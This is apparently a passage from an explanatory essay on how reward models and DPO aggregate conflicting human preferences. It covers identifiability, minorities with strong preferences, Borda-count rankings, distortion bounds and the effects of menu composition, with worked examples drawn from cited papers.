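|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 60% | 30% | 10% | 1.79 | 1.10 |
| Hard prompt | 20% | 10% | 70% | −1.25 | −1.95 |

Without the third option, people would choose A over B by two to one on both prompts, and the reward model's scores would not distinguish the prompts. With the third option, the system can decline to answer the hard prompt. In an experiment on film reviews, a system that used this option as a threshold accepted 70% fewer unacceptable answers.

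The zero point depends on an accurate record of rejections. If a developer deletes half of them to balance the dataset, every reward rises by ln 2, or 0.69, and an answer that had a reward of −0.5 passes the threshold. Rho and Lee also allow for people applying stricter standards to some prompts, such as factual questions. A positive reward then means "good enough for this prompt", and comparing rewards doesn't show which of two answers to different prompts is better.

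### Rewards in a changed environment

Skalse and colleagues study agents that take many steps and receive a reward at each one. If people choose between clips of behaviour by total reward, with logit noise of known sensitivity, and the menus include clips of every length, their choices identify the reward of every step that can occur. If people see only complete runs, some ambiguity remains, but it doesn't affect which behaviour is best in that environment. Choices without noise may not be enough to identify even the best behaviour, because they reveal only how the options rank. An agent in an uncertain world also needs to know how much better one outcome is than another, so that it can weigh a small sure gain against a chance of a large one.

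Ambiguity about an agent's rewards can be harmless in one environment but matter in another. Suppose a button opens door A or door B with equal probability, and a developer infers rewards from how often an expert presses it. Rewards of 10 for door A and 0 for door B fit just as well as 0 and 10, because pressing the button is worth 5 either way. If the button in a new environment opens door A 90% of the time, pressing it is worth 9 under the first reward function and 1 under the second. Choices between clips that show which door opened would have distinguished the two. But no choices about the old environment can identify the reward for a third door that was always locked there.

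### When a minority cares more

Differences between people cause a problem even if the system never leaves its original task, because, as the discussion of repeated answers showed, the more popular answer can have the lower average utility. Suppose 30% of people value answer a over answer b by 5, the other 70% value b over a by 1, and everyone chooses with the same logit noise. The share who choose a is

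0.3 × 1/(1 + e⁻⁵) + 0.7 × 1/(1 + e¹) = 0.298 + 0.188 = 48.6%

A model with a single utility for each answer fits this share exactly when b's utility is 0.055 higher than a's. But the average utility difference is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 in favour of a.

Training carries this over into behaviour. If the original model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.1, a system trained on the fitted rewards gives b 63% of the time. A system trained on average utility would give a more than 99.9% of the time. If the minority valued a over b by 50 instead of 5, a's share of the choices in the training data would barely rise, to 48.8%.

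A larger sample can't correct this, because a population in which everyone prefers b by 0.055 also chooses a 48.6% of the time, and in that population b does have the higher average utility. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves, for people who always choose the answer they prefer, that anonymous comparisons can't in general identify even the order of average utilities.

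*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to any continuous form of noise by diluting strong preferences. In our example, suppose we make everyone's utilities 100 times larger, then replace a random 99% of the people with people who are indifferent. The average utility difference is still 0.8 in favour of a, but a's share is now 49.8%, and further dilution brings it as close to 50% as we like. If we swap a and b throughout, b has the higher average utility, and a's share again approaches 50%. So no fixed number of anonymous comparisons can guarantee doing better than guessing which answer has the higher average utility.

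Knowing the annotators' types removes the obstacle. Suppose there are ten equally common types. Three value a more than b by 5, and seven value b more than a by 1. If a panel with one person of each type judges the pair, the probability that all ten choose a, divided by the probability that all ten choose b, is exp(3 × 5 − 7 × 1) = e⁸. The logarithm of this ratio is 8, exactly ten times the average utility difference of 0.8. A developer can therefore train on unanimous panels alone, but in this example only about one panel in 10,000 is unanimous.

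Shirali and colleagues prove that a broad class of methods that train the language model directly cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any such method that converges on the right system must ignore every panel whose members disagree. The alternative is to fit a separate reward model to each type and average them. In a test with three simulated types who cared about length, training on unanimous panels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%.

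### Average win rates

Suppose the developer fits a single utility to pairwise comparisons of more than two answers, drawing both answers in each comparison independently from a pool that contains every answer equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards then rank the answers by average win rate, which is how often people prefer an answer to another one from the pool. The voting rule that ranks candidates this way is called the Borda count.

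In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a review of how training combines conflicting preferences, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof that fitted rewards rank the answers in any pool by average win rate. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate must equal its actual one. The predicted rate for an answer with reward r is the average of 1/(1 + exp(r_z − r)) over the answers z in the pool. This average rises with r, so an answer with a higher win rate must have a higher reward. Shirali and colleagues derive the same ordering for DPO, where it determines which answers become more likely relative to the original model.

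Except for some unusual distributions, this order matches average utility if people's departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers. It can differ when some answers are more divisive than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a US programme for low-income students. Training on users' choices teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less, which greatly harms the students who need them.

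An example from Shirali and colleagues shows how a bland answer can come out on top:

| | Short summary | Medium summary | Long summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for a third of people | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for another third | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for the final third | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average win rate against the other two | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but the highest win rate. The gap in win rates is small, so training would favour it only slightly, but given its average reward, it should have become the least likely of the three.

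Win rates also depend on which answers the developer includes. In another of their examples, half the people give three answers rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The second answer has the highest average reward. It also has the highest win rate if the third answer makes up 2% of the pool and the others split the rest equally. If the third answer's share rises to 4%, the first answer has the highest win rate, though nobody's preferences have changed. A few extra paraphrases of the third answer could cause this shift. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies, but the developer then has to decide how to measure similarity.

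To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues estimated each political group's utilities from its answers to 1,519 Pew opinion survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. These figures assume that a logit model describes each group, so they show that reversals can occur with utilities estimated from real survey answers, but not how often they occur in AI training data.

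Mixing choices made under two instructions has a similar effect to mixing choices made by two kinds of people. In the HH-RLHF dataset, annotators judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness choices preferred the harmful answer to a safe one for 52% of these prompts. The figure was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness choices and 25% for a model trained on both.

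They then fitted a distribution of utilities to each answer and scored it by the bottom 1% of that distribution, which penalizes answers that do badly by either standard. This reduced the combined model's rate to 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method is a useful safeguard, but it assumes that the utilities of the two answers vary independently, and choices between pairs provide limited evidence of whether they do.

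Reward models that compute scores from features can do worse than the Borda count, which ranks answers by win rate. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the Borda count ranks the preferred answer higher, because it must have the higher win rate. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can rank the two the wrong way round, because the weights that best fit the other comparisons may reverse this one.

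### How much average utility training can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the damage by the distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the trained system's average utility. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose by the logit model with sensitivity α.

Our example fits this scale if α is 5, the minority values a at 1 and b at 0, and the majority values a at 0 and b at 0.2. Always giving a yields an average utility of 0.30 and always giving b yields 0.14, so a system that always gives b has a ratio of 2.1. If the majority instead valued a at 0.8 and b at 1, every choice probability would be the same, but the ratio would be only 1.2. The distortion takes all such possible utilities into account.

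If each person makes one comparison, every training method has a distortion of at least

(α/2) × (1 + e^(−α)) / (1 − e^(−α))

which is about 1.1 when α is 1 and 2.5 when α is 5. Less noise makes the worst case worse, because near-certain choices hide how strong a preference is.

RLHF can do worse than this minimum. Without a penalty for moving away from the original model, its distortion is at least about α when α is large, and at most proportional to α². If the system must stay close to the original model, the distortion can grow exponentially with α. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mixture of answers that people prefer at least half the time to any other permitted mixture. Its distortion is about α/2 for large α, which is the best possible, even when the system must stay close to the original model. It doesn't help with the 30/70 population, because with only two answers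 it also picks b.

These are worst cases, and Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time. They don't measure how much a typical chatbot's users lose.

### Should average utility be the goal?

The claim that a is better by 0.8 depends on comparing strengths of preference between people. Some economists and philosophers deny that such comparisons are meaningful, and on their view training didn't miss any fact about which answer is better for the population. Even if they are meaningful, log-odds of 5 might reflect a strong preference or very consistent choices. If the minority's choices are more than 2.1 times as sensitive to utility as the majority's, b has the higher average utility. If we instead set the utility of each person's better answer to 1 and worse answer to 0, b also has the higher average, 0.7 to 0.3.

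That reply is a strong answer to the 30/70 example, but not to every criticism of the Borda count. Even someone who rejects comparing utilities between people would find it hard to defend a ranking of two answers that reverses when the developer adds paraphrases of a third. People can also object to a reward model that reverses a unanimous preference without adding up anyone's utilities.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average by arguing that other ways of combining utilities depend on constants that people's choices don't identify. One example is Nash welfare, the product of people's utilities, which favours answers that nobody finds very bad. If one answer gives two people utilities of 2 and 2 and another gives them 3 and 1, the products are 4 and 3, so the first answer ranks higher. Adding 10 to both of the second person's utilities changes none of that person's choices, but the products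 become 24 and 33, which reverses the ranking. The same change raises the average for both answers equally, so their ranking by average stays the same.

This argument shows that the average is convenient for choice data, but convenience isn't a moral reason to prefer it. Shirali and colleagues accept that the decision is social and political, and that a policymaker might give more weight to disadvantaged people. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Annotators who knew that strong preferences counted for more would also have a reason to exaggerate, though the Borda count gives them incentives to misreport too.

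### Changing the number of answers

Even if a developer is content with what most people prefer, changing the mix of answers on the menu can reverse the result. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, consider a population in which 60% like one kind of answer, 40% like another, and nobody cares about differences within a kind. If a menu contains one answer of each kind, 60% choose the more popular kind. If it contains two answers of that kind, they get 30% each and the other answer gets 40%. A logit model fitted to choices from the larger menu gives the less popular kind a higher reward, by ln(4/3), or about 0.29.

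The logit fails here because it assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), while near-copies take votes from each other. Popular answers suffer most if the language model already produces them often. For menus of three, the condition in *RLHF and IIA* implies that if the model produces the popular kind with probability p, training favours the other kind whenever fewer than (1 + p)/3 of people like the popular kind. At p = 0.9, training favours the other kind even when 63% of people like the popular one.

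Xu and colleagues tested this with one prompt, which asked whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to give concise answers and GPT-4 more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators and was instructed to look for an informative answer 70% of the time and a concise one otherwise. A reward model trained on 800 menus, each with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer, picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. A reward model trained on 800 menus with three GPT-4 answers instead of one did so in fewer than 50%.

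This happens because the three GPT-4 answers split 70% of the choices, or about 23% each, while the single GPT-3.5 answer gets 30%. The experiment used simulated annotators, one prompt and a deliberately unbalanced set of answers, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how often it harms real training.

Breaking each choice into pairs wouldn't have helped. If the developer records the chosen answer as beating each of the other three, choosing a GPT-3.5 answer adds three wins over GPT-4, but choosing a GPT-4 answer adds only one win over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 then appears to win 56% of the comparisons between the two.

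Full rankings would have restored the right order. Suppose 70% of annotators rank all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer and 30% rank them all below it. If these rankings are split into pairs, GPT-4 wins 70% of its comparisons with GPT-3.5, which matches the split among annotators. Fitting the Plackett–Luce model to the whole rankings also favours GPT-4, but overstates its share at about 80%. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao found that whole rankings give more precise estimates when the logit model is right, but it is wrong here, and the pairs are more accurate.

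Some methods fail even when each choice is between two options. Inclusive learning, which aims to reproduce the variety of people's preferences, uses the probability that a language model gives an answer as that answer's weight in the logit model. Suppose 60% of people prefer one message, which has ten possible wordings, and 40% prefer another, which has a hundred. Inclusive learning would make each wording of the popular message 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the other, so the popular message would appear only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues suggest that this would push language models towards long answers, since a long message has more possible wordings.

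### Training on ranked choices

Larger menus can still produce better systems. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends DPO to choices of the best answer from several and to rankings of the top two. It combines each format with two models of choice, the logit and a version of the Mallows model. The Mallows version assumes a central ranking of the answers and makes each one less likely to be chosen by a fixed factor for every better answer on the menu. If the factor is one half, people choose the best of three answers 57% of the time, the second best 29% and the worst 14%, however large or small the differences in quality.

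They trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in each way and measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of a reference model, on two sets of test questions:

| Training choices | Choice model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | Logit (DPO) | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% |
| Pairs | Mallows | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% |
| Best of several | Logit | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% |
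| Best of several | Mallows | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% |
| Top two | Logit | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% |
| Top two | Mallows | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% |

Moving from pairs to larger menus raised the logit's score on AlpacaEval 2 by about eight percentage points, but switching to the Mallows model while keeping the pairs raised the score by about as much. Adjusting for answer length removes nearly all of both gains. Some improvement remains on Arena-Hard, but those scores are not adjusted for length. With another language model, Gemma-2-9B-it, top-two training with the Mallows model beat DPO by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 but trailed it by 2.4 points after the length adjustment.

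None of this is evidence that larger menus identified anyone's utilities. Tang and Feng assume that their data identify the rewards, and the choices came from an existing reward model, not from people. The best overall results came from the Mallows model, in which choice probabilities depend only on the order of the answers. A developer who chose it for its performance would have a better chatbot by these measures, but no estimate of how much more anyone values one answer than another.
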